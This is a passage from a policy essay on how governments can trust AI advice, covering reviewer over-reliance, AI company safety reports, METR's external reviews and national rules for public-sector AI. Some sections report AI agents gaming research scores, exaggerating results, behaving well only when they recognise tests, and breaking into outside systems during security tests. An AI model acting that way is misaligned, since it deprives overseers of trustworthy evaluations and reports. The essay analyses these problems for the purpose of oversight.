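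This is a strong argument against letting reviewers overrule an accurate system whenever they have doubts, but it does not show that governments should remove the reviewers. The calculation treats every error as equally harmful. In the used-car case, review would have been worthwhile if accepting wrong advice did more than about 2.2 times as much harm as rejecting right advice. For a decision such as whether to launch missiles, the ratio is far higher. The researchers also knew how accurate their systems were, whereas a ministry may rely on an accuracy record from different conditions.

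A reviewer's doubts can also be useful when she doesn't make the final decision. If she could send doubtful advice for an independent check, her 24 mistaken rejections would delay the ministry instead of becoming 24 wrong decisions. As with the flood barriers, this works only when delay does little enough harm.

### Changes that helped reviewers

A useful change makes people reject more wrong advice without rejecting more right advice. Shaw and Nave achieved this in their third experiment, with 450 people. Half of them earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. Among people who consulted the chatbot, those with payment and feedback rejected 42.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the other group. They also followed slightly more of its right answers (92.2% compared with 87.6%).

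The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, but Jones and colleagues' results suggest that feedback matters a great deal. Even with both, people who asked the AI for an answer and got a wrong one still accepted it more than half the time.

Another approach, called *cognitive forcing*, makes people think before they accept advice, for example by having them give their own answer first. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which it reduced over-reliance but required more effort. It does not always prevent over-reliance, which still occurred in the physician study even though every doctor answered first.

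Mishra and colleagues describe two more promising results from earlier research. In one study, people made better use of advice when they gave their opinion on each part of a decision and then discussed any conflicts with the system. In another, people who saw inconsistencies within an explanation relied less on wrong answers in particular. Consistency checks could expose similar conflicts in a model's advice.

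Sources can also help, if people read them. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants opened at least one of the links they were given only 22% to 28% of the time. A ministry could print the relevant passage beside each claim and ask the reviewer to write down what the passage proves. Chanda and colleagues propose a similar system that would show whether a source establishes the answer or is only about the same subject. Nobody has yet shown that this would have stopped the doctors from giving up right answers.

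Ministries rarely get quick feedback on real decisions, but they could create some by mixing old cases with known outcomes into a reviewer's work, attaching wrong advice to some of them, and telling her afterwards how she did. Suppose she rejects 15 of 20 pieces of wrong advice and 4 of 20 pieces of right advice. By the rule above, her review improves accuracy as long as the system is right less than 79% of the time. If the system is more accurate than that, she should send doubtful cases for a check instead of overruling it. The planted errors would have to resemble the system's real ones, because a reviewer who is good at spotting invented studies may still miss a bad assumption about how fast snow will melt.

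## AI judgments about the safety of AI

A ministry can test its reviewers on old cases only if somebody knows the right answers, and nobody has verified answers about whether an advanced AI system is safe. Governments rely largely on assessments by the companies that build and sell these systems, and those companies increasingly use AI to produce the evidence.

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, investigated four security tests in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. Claude's instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had given it internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a search by AI agents first led the company to three of the incidents but missed the files containing the fourth. Staff found those files while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic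 then scanned about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first filter had flagged and found nothing else as serious. No team of people could have read that many transcripts, so this finding depends on Claude's judgment of its own conduct.

Anthropic also wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of *misalignment*, in which a system acts on goals its developers did not intend. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company later retreated from this claim, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that it could have handled the letter better.

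### Research with a score

AI is already good at some safety research. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes teams of AI agents that tried to correct ten known faults in small language models, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and trained the model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the result on three to five tests. The agent could repeat this process for up to 48 hours. The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

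Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the faults. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic reports that on deception, the AI agents closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, and the human researchers closed 20%. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while each AI result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison, but they conclude that AI can supply promising methods for people to refine.

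Reviews of the agents' work found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly rerunning the same model to get a better score by chance. None of these methods became a reported result. However, the agents and the final reviewer were all versions of Claude Opus 4.8, so the reviewer could have missed the kinds of cheating that this model is bad at recognising.

The methods may also have done harm that the scores did not measure. After training, all ten models were worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 percentage points. The methods passed the check on general ability because each drop was small enough to be due to chance, but drops in all ten models suggest that the training made them worse.

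### Research without a score

Mistakes matter little when an agent's ideas can be scored, because the agent can discard 149 bad ideas and keep the one good one. Without a score, someone has to judge the ideas, and AI is much worse at this.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested models on 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers had scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The best model, Claude Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. With only 92 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the model runs from about 50% to 70%, so its true rate of agreement may be barely above chance.

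The test has weaknesses. A reader commenting on *TASTE* estimated that the experts spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought the model had too little opportunity to think or look things up. The experts' preferences may also be wrong.

Even the human figure allows many errors. Suppose that 10 of 100 AI-written proposals are good, and that a judge accepts 60% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones. A reliable score would identify all 10 good proposals, but she accepts only 6 of them, along with 36 bad ones, so one in seven of the proposals she accepts is good. If she accepts 77% of the good ones and 23% of the bad ones, the share rises to about one in four.

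AI agents can make their work harder to judge by exaggerating results in their write-ups. Suppose an agent reports that its new training method works as well as the best human-designed one, when it achieves only a small part of that method's gain. Researchers who can measure the gain will discover the exaggeration, but an official reading a similar write-up about whether a future system will stay under human control has no such measurement to check it against.

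Many weak studies may not together make a strong case that an AI system is safe. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that automated research could produce a dangerously misleading case for safety even if no AI system tries to sabotage it, because the studies would share assumptions and the AI agents conducting them would share training. Agreement among such studies would add little evidence, just as agreement among the foot-and-mouth models added little because they relied on the same records.

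Reading the agents' work more closely is hard. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes projects at the research organisation Arcadia Impact that each produced a couple of hundred jargon-filled sets of code changes. Researchers who looked through the logs often got the wrong impression.

### Advice from an interested party

When no score can settle the question, a government has to decide how much to trust what a company says. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a decision-maker can learn from an adviser who knows more but wants something different.

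Suppose a company knows how dangerous its system is on a scale from 0 to 100, but its regulator doesn't. The regulator wants to set restrictions at the same number, and the company wants them 10 points lower. If the regulator believed the company's report, a company with a risk of 50 would report 40. The regulator would expect this and add 10, so the company would report 30, and soon the regulator could learn nothing from exact figures.

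A vaguer message can still be believable. Suppose the company says only whether the risk is above or below 70, and the regulator sets restrictions at the middle of the reported range, either 85 or 35. A company with a risk of 50 wants restrictions of 40, which is closer to 35, so it truthfully says "below". A company with a risk of 80 wants restrictions of 70, which is closer to 85, so it truthfully says "above". The cutoff must be 70 because a company with exactly that risk wants restrictions of 60, which is equally far from 35 and 85.

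The company can convey more when its interests are closer to the regulator's. If it wanted restrictions only 1 point lower than the regulator did, it could credibly distinguish up to seven levels of risk. If it wanted them 25 or more points lower, the regulator could learn nothing from what it said.

The model omits the lawsuits and damaged reputations that real companies face if they mislead people. Companies also have conflicting interests, since a company may want investors to think its systems are powerful and regulators to think they are harmless. An admission against a company's interests deserves more weight. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

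The same report contained an example of a vague message. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. The public statement may well have been true, but readers could not tell from it whether the factor was 1.97 or 1.2.

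### What METR found in October

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models probably have no strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment the company doesn't know about is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from most other kinds of misalignment. The report also includes Claude's own review of this argument. Anthropic asked METR to review the report, so METR compared the private and public versions.

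Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR changed none of the review's conclusions before publication.

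Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk from the models it had in July 2026. But they thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

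These conclusions are consistent. A footbridge may be safe because only cyclists use it, even if the engineer's calculations are poor, but those calculations would not justify letting lorries across. Similarly, a judgment that an AI system is safe because its capabilities are limited needs renewing whenever those capabilities improve.

METR's agreement is also weaker evidence than it might appear. Suppose a minister thinks there is an 80% chance that the risk is low. If METR would agree 95% of the time when the risk was low and 60% when it was high, its agreement should raise her confidence only to 86%. METR's criticisms are more informative, because Anthropic had no reason to want them published and METR had seen the examples behind them.

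### The redacted evidence

In November, METR published a much deeper study of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, interviewing about fifteen Anthropic employees and examining internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

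METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions freely and tell readers where a redaction mattered, but it could not reveal what had been redacted.

The public can still examine the benchmark scores. METR's main analysis of them gives a speed-up of 1.9 times, but other reasonable choices give from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gives 1.4. Someone who checks this evidence can conclude that progress has probably accelerated, perhaps only slightly. Anyone who accepts "about twice" is partly deferring to METR, which acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

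Anthropic said that the redacted details could help other developers go faster. This is a serious reason, especially for people who want AI development to slow down, but it also suits a company with commercial secrets. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed why buyers should be suspicious when a seller who could prove a product's quality stays silent, because sellers with good news would share it. That inference is much weaker here, since Anthropic would want to hide a useful research technique whether the evidence about risk was reassuring or worrying.

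The study did change what the public knew. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, though it said it was relying on expectations about future models, not observations of current ones.

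### Who chooses the reviewer

METR gives the public evidence it could not get from Anthropic alone, but Anthropic decides how much. METR worked at Anthropic's invitation, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data. For an evaluation published in September (METR, 2026), METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

METR takes no payment from AI companies but accepts free use of their models. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that this access is worth a great deal of money and that METR is not independent. METR has about 35 employees to Anthropic's thousands, shares a building with some AI company staff, and gets some of its funding indirectly from investors in Anthropic. Most importantly, Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, whereas nobody can withdraw a bank regulator's access.

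These are good reasons to want a different arrangement, but they don't show that METR's findings were biased. METR criticised Anthropic's monitoring and contradicted the impression left by the company's public statement on research speed. METR also seems to have changed its mind. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up.

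There is experimental evidence, though from an industry very different from AI, that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked affects how truthfully they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, studied pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and their factories then polluted less.

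A government could assign and pay AI reviewers in the same way, but it could not easily recheck their findings. An inspector can repeat a chimney measurement, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, according to *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026). Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. She worries that the word "auditing" implies that companies make standard claims that someone could confirm or refute, which they don't. Outside reviewers can therefore check whether a company's public account matches its private evidence, but they cannot yet show that the evidence is good enough.

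Anthropic has since loosened its control. In October, six METR staff began receiving nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team, and the company cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. Such access need not require heavy secrecy. METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions, apart from the exceptions it listed.

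Where secrecy is justified, officials could read the evidence without publishing it. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic's evidence. This would help the officials who have to decide, but citizens would still have to take their word for what the evidence showed.

### Passing tests without knowledge

Even a reviewer with full access would depend on tests, and an adviser can pass some tests without deserving trust. In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can become well calibrated, whatever the weather does. Over time, for example, it would rain on about 40% of the days for which he forecast a 40% chance of rain.

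Foster later published a simpler method. In outline, the forecaster uses only round figures, such as 0%, 10% and 20%, and keeps a tally of how often rain followed each one. If any figure has been exactly right so far, or is still unused, he announces it. Otherwise, some figure that has been too low must sit just below one that has been too high, because 0% can never be too high and 100% can never be too low. He tosses a coin to choose between those two.

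Suppose a forecaster has made 100 forecasts of 40% and 100 of 50%, and rain followed 50 of the first group and 40 of the second. He tosses a coin to choose between the two figures for tomorrow. If it rains, choosing 50% improves the record for 50%, and if it stays dry, choosing 40% improves the record for 40%. The weather can't depend on a coin he has not yet tossed, so no pattern of rain can keep making both records worse. When one record is further off than the other, he weights the coin towards the figure with the better record. In the long run, his errors shrink to about the size of the gap between neighbouring figures, and he can make that gap as small as he likes.

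A weather forecaster who gives the average chance of rain every day can be well calibrated, but his forecasts would be useless for deciding when to carry an umbrella. Comparing them with a better forecaster's for the same days would reveal this. An AI adviser should therefore have to outperform rivals and simple baselines as well as be calibrated. Testing this requires a long series of outcomes, and a company that rates the risk of catastrophe as "low" twice a year will not build up a record that anyone can score in time.

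Safety tests are meant to predict how an AI system will behave in real use, but a system that can tell a test from real use may behave well only when it is being tested. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI adviser is unsafe and misbehaves in 2% of cases. If it cannot recognise tests, passing 200 of them should reduce that chance to about 0.2%. If it recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in those, passing 200 reduces the chance only to about 7%. If it recognises every test, the chance stays at 10% however many it passes.

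The UK government's AI Security Institute and Anthropic disagree about why newer Claude models behaved better than an earlier one in a safety evaluation. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the possible explanations are better training and awareness of being tested. More tests of the same kind would not settle the disagreement. Records of the models' behavior in ordinary use would be better evidence, but they depend on Anthropic's monitoring, which METR found to be weaker than the public evidence suggested.

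## Rules governments have set for their own use of AI

Governments can do little about how a company assesses its own models, but they can control how their officials use AI. The United States, the European Union, Canada and Australia have each written rules for this, although the EU's main duties do not yet apply. The rules were written mostly for decisions about individual people, such as refusing someone a benefit, and they fit less well when AI advises a minister.

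### Four sets of rules

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a White House budget office order known as M-25-21, requires US agencies to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The order presumes that some uses are high-impact, including diagnosing patients and deciding who keeps a benefit. Agencies had until April 2026 to document the safeguards, and must stop using any high-impact system that lacks them.

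The EU's AI Act instead lists kinds of "high-risk" system in an annex. The fields include employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to a law firm's summary, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The duties for these systems were due to begin in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then and intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless someone significantly changes their design first.

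The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies when a system helps make an administrative decision, meaning one that affects somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests. The department fills in a questionnaire, and the score puts the system at one of four impact levels, with more duties at higher levels.

Australia has a policy on government use of AI but no general law. The Digital Transformation Agency, which runs the policy, says a use case is in scope if the AI's use, misuse or failure could lead to "more than insignificant harm" to people or communities. The current version took effect on 15 December 2025 and gave agencies 12 months to begin assessing new uses.

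| | Checks before use | Human control | What the public sees | Who approves or makes exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Tests that reflect real-world results; impact assessment, with a reviewer from the same agency | Oversight "suitable" for the use, and a fail-safe where practicable | Yearly list of AI uses; summaries of waivers | The agency's chief AI officer can waive any safeguard |
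| European Union (from December 2027) | Provider tests the system; public bodies assess its effects on fundamental rights | Trained overseers can disregard or reverse its output, or stop it | Entry in an EU database, with exceptions for areas such as policing | A national regulator can allow early use for urgent reasons, such as protecting life |
| Canada | Tests for bias and data quality; expert review from level II | A person makes the final decision at levels III and IV | Questionnaire results; the review or a summary | Department's head approves level III, Treasury Board level IV; a central board considers exceptions |
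| Australia | Impact assessment | Guidance asks whether the decision-maker keeps the final judgment "where appropriate" | Agency's statement on its use of AI | A board or senior executive in the agency governs high-risk uses |

The US waiver is the easiest to obtain, because the officer who grants it works for the agency that wants it. She must find in writing that the safeguard would increase overall risk or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". She must also report the waiver to the budget office within 30 days and renew it every year. In small, short pilots that she certifies, the agency has to apply the safeguards only where practicable. Canada's directive covers any pilot whose output contributes to decisions about real people.

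Canada's expert reviewers can come from universities or campaign groups, so they may be more independent than a US agency's own staff. But the Government of Canada (2025) tells departments to select the reviewers themselves, and they may hire a contractor. This risks the kind of conflict of interest that researchers found among pollution auditors in Gujarat. The US government already has a similar problem. Dudley (2026) reports in *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* that cloud companies pay the "independent" assessors who check their security claims.

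The Canadian questionnaire can also give opaque systems too low a risk score. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, it has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points, and a department that doesn't know an answer should choose the option with the lowest score. Suppose a system would score 92 points, or 54%, if the department could answer everything, which would put it at level III. If the seller keeps its training data secret and the unknown answers lower the score by 10 points, the system falls to 49%, which is level II. The computer may then decide cases with no person involved. Giving unknown answers the highest score would be much safer, and would give sellers a reason to disclose more.

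Not all of the rules would have covered Robodebt. The US order excludes systems that follow only rules written by people, as Robodebt's income averaging did. Canada's directive covers simple rule-based systems but exempts those that merely automate calculations. It would apply to Robodebt only if dividing a year's income by 26 counted as a judgment about what someone had earned rather than a calculation.

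### Which care homes to close

Suppose a national ministry funds 300 care homes and buys an opaque model that ranks them for closure by cost, condition and local demand. The model recommends closing 20 homes, which house 1,000 residents in total, and the minister may accept or reject the list.

In the United States, the model would be high-impact if its ranking was a principal basis for the closures, because they would affect residents' health and their access to a public service. The ministry would then have to test the model beforehand. If the seller withheld the code, officials could enter descriptions of invented homes and see how the ranking changed. The ministry might argue that the ranking was only one input, because the minister also read a budget report and visited some of the homes. The order's wording should make that argument difficult, because it allows a decision to have more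 than one principal basis.

The EU's duties would probably not apply even after 2027. The annex's entry on public services covers systems that assess whether particular people qualify for those services, and a ranking of care homes does not assess individual people. If the ministry then used the model to decide which residents should get places in the remaining homes, the duties would apply.

In Canada, whether the Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies could depend on who makes the decision. If an official ended one home's funding under existing rules, that would be an administrative decision about a business, and the directive would apply. The harm to residents would be hard to reverse, which points to impact level III or IV, with a published review. If the minister announced a programme to close 20 homes, that would probably count as a policy decision. The Government of Canada's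 *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* only suggests voluntary compliance for systems that support policy decisions.

The Australian policy would apply most clearly, because moving frail people can harm them. According to ACS (2025), an association of technology professionals, a board or senior executive must govern high-risk uses and review them every year, and the agency must report the remaining risks to the Digital Transformation Agency. Residents might learn very little from these reviews and reports, since most of the scrutiny happens inside government. A yearly review would also come too late for homes that had already closed.

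### The human-review exemption

According to Froude's *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (2026), the US Department of Homeland Security has used the "principal basis" test to keep several tools off the high-impact list, even though they belong to categories that the order presumes are high-impact. Froude is an analyst at Democracy Forward, a legal group that has often sued the Trump administration. The department says it does not rely fully on the tools' output, because a person reviews it before acting.

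One of the tools is a surveillance tower that scans the border, judges whether a moving object is likely to be a person and alerts agents. The department says the tower is not high-impact because its AI "merely alerts" agents to things it has learned to recognise. Froude replies that agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where the government sends armed officers. She adds that nobody can review an output without being influenced by it.

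The order's text gives the department some support. A footnote says that AI can play a part in a high-impact activity without being a principal basis for it, and an agent who answers an alert must still decide whether to stop anyone. But the order also says that AI can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight", so having a human reviewer does not by itself determine whether the AI is high-impact.

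Froude's point about influence goes too far, because it would make almost any information a principal basis for what follows. A better test is what the agents would have done without the alert. In the tower case, they would usually not have gone to that spot, so her argument about it is convincing. An officer who already has strong evidence against a suspect and uses AI only to confirm an address has a much better claim to the exemption. The department could support its position by recording what other evidence reviewers had and how often they decided against the AI.

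The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, reports in *Meaningful human involvement* that most of the employers it examined also thought their recruitment tools only supported decisions. The evidence indicated that in practice the tools were making the decisions alone.

EU data protection law restricts decisions about people that a computer makes alone. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a Dutch regulator's paper, quotes EU guidance that an organisation cannot escape these restrictions "by fabricating human involvement". The AI Act has an exemption for listed systems that do not materially influence a decision, but it does not cover systems that profile people.

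Canada's directive avoids most of this argument because it applies even if a system only gives an officer a score or a summary while she is deciding a case, and she makes the final decision. This covers many minor uses, but the directive's impact levels keep the requirements for those fairly light. The US could adopt the same wording and keep its stricter safeguards for the uses that matter most.

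The US order requires agencies to publish a summary of their reasons when they decide that a presumed high-impact use is not high-impact. Froude could criticise the department's reasons because the department had published them. But the order creates no rights for the public, so someone stopped by agents after a false alert cannot rely on it in court.

### Advice to ministers

A duty of human oversight adds almost nothing when AI advises a minister, because the minister makes the final decision anyway. A right of appeal does not help much either. A mother who loses her childcare benefit can ask an official to review her case, but if the government changes the benefit's rate for everyone, there is no individual case to review. Testing, expert review and publication are the most useful duties for such advice, but they apply only if the rules cover it.

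These rules differ in whether they would cover the reservoir recommendation. It would probably count as high-impact in the United States, where the definition includes effects on critical infrastructure and public safety. Canada's directive probably wouldn't cover it, because lowering the government's own reservoir is not a decision about a particular client. The EU's annex covers safety components in the supply of water, but under the July amendment a system has a safety function only if its provider intended it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The annex might therefore cover a system sold for flood protection but not a similar one sold for making better use of water.

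A recommendation could escape all four sets of rules. Suppose an adviser asks an ordinary chatbot whether to cut a tax and puts its answer in a memo to the minister. The EU's annex does not list tax policy, and Canada's directive does not cover it. A US agency could say the minister had other reasons, and an Australian one could judge that a memo does no significant harm. More likely, nobody would think the question needed assessing as a use of AI.

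Governments have a reason for leaving most advice out of their AI rules. Canada's guide excludes research, brainstorming and drafting when they do not affect anyone's rights. An official who needed an expert review before asking a chatbot for ideas would stop asking, or would hide having asked. Ministers also take untested advice from lobbyists and friends. But the exclusion makes little sense for a model that a ministry has bought to decide which care homes to close. If the rules applied based on how much harm the resulting policy could do and how hard it would be to reverse, they would cover the care-home model but not the brainstorming.

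### Whether agencies comply

There is little evidence on compliance, partly because many of the duties are new. Australia's Department of Social Services, which is responsible for welfare policy, reported in January 2026 that it was still developing its process for assessing AI uses. It aimed to finish by 1 December, according to its statement, which ANU Cybernetics collected.

The Robodebt inquiry had recommended going further than an internal policy, with a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to monitor them. The government accepted both recommendations but has carried out neither, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026). The Attorney-General's Department received over 40 submissions in a public consultation, according to its page *Automated Decision-Making Reform*. In July 2026 the government again said it would develop a framework (Pollock, 2026, *Govt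 to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*).

For most of a year, an automated tool made the final decisions on support packages for older Australians. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, said officials could not override the tool even when they believed it was wrong. The government allowed overrides only after complaints, an ombudsman's investigation and a revolt in the Senate, and only for results that are "clearly incorrect". Chaney was promoting her bill to require human override for high-risk decisions across government, but the head of the Council on the Ageing also said the tool had operated without human oversight. The government is unlikely to support the bill because it is preparing its own safeguards, according to a news report on Kate Chaney's website (2026).

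Officials who cannot correct an obvious mistake are in a worse position than the Dutch caseworkers, who at least checked the families the computer selected. The Australian case also shows that guidance to use human judgment only "where appropriate" is weak, because the agency that wants to automate a decision also decides when human judgment is appropriate.

### Answering for AI that agencies buy

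Agencies often buy AI instead of building it, which lets them blame the vendor when something goes wrong. Sill (2026), in *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes*, argues that agencies should face enforceable accountability for both the AI they buy and the AI they build. Sill works for the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank. He gives the example of a system that wrongly marks a benefit application as suspicious and delays the payment.

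There is a strong case for the agency to compensate an applicant harmed by a mistake in an AI system it bought. The applicant did not choose the seller and has no contract with it, while the agency chose the system and could have demanded tests before paying. The usual objection is that taxpayers would pay for a company's mistake. The agency could reduce that cost by compensating the applicant first and then recovering the money from the seller, if its contract allowed this and it had enough access to the system to show what had gone wrong. Canada's directive helps because it requires departments to keep the right to test proprietary systems and to let outsiders audit them.

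Liability works much less well for advice. Suppose the ministry closes the 20 care homes and 70 of the 1,000 residents die within three months, when 50 would have died anyway. The closures caused 20 of the deaths, but nobody can tell which ones. Each family can show only a 29% chance that the move was responsible, and civil courts usually require more than 50%, so all 70 families could lose. If the law instead gave each family 29% of full compensation, the ministry would pay for about the 20 deaths it caused.
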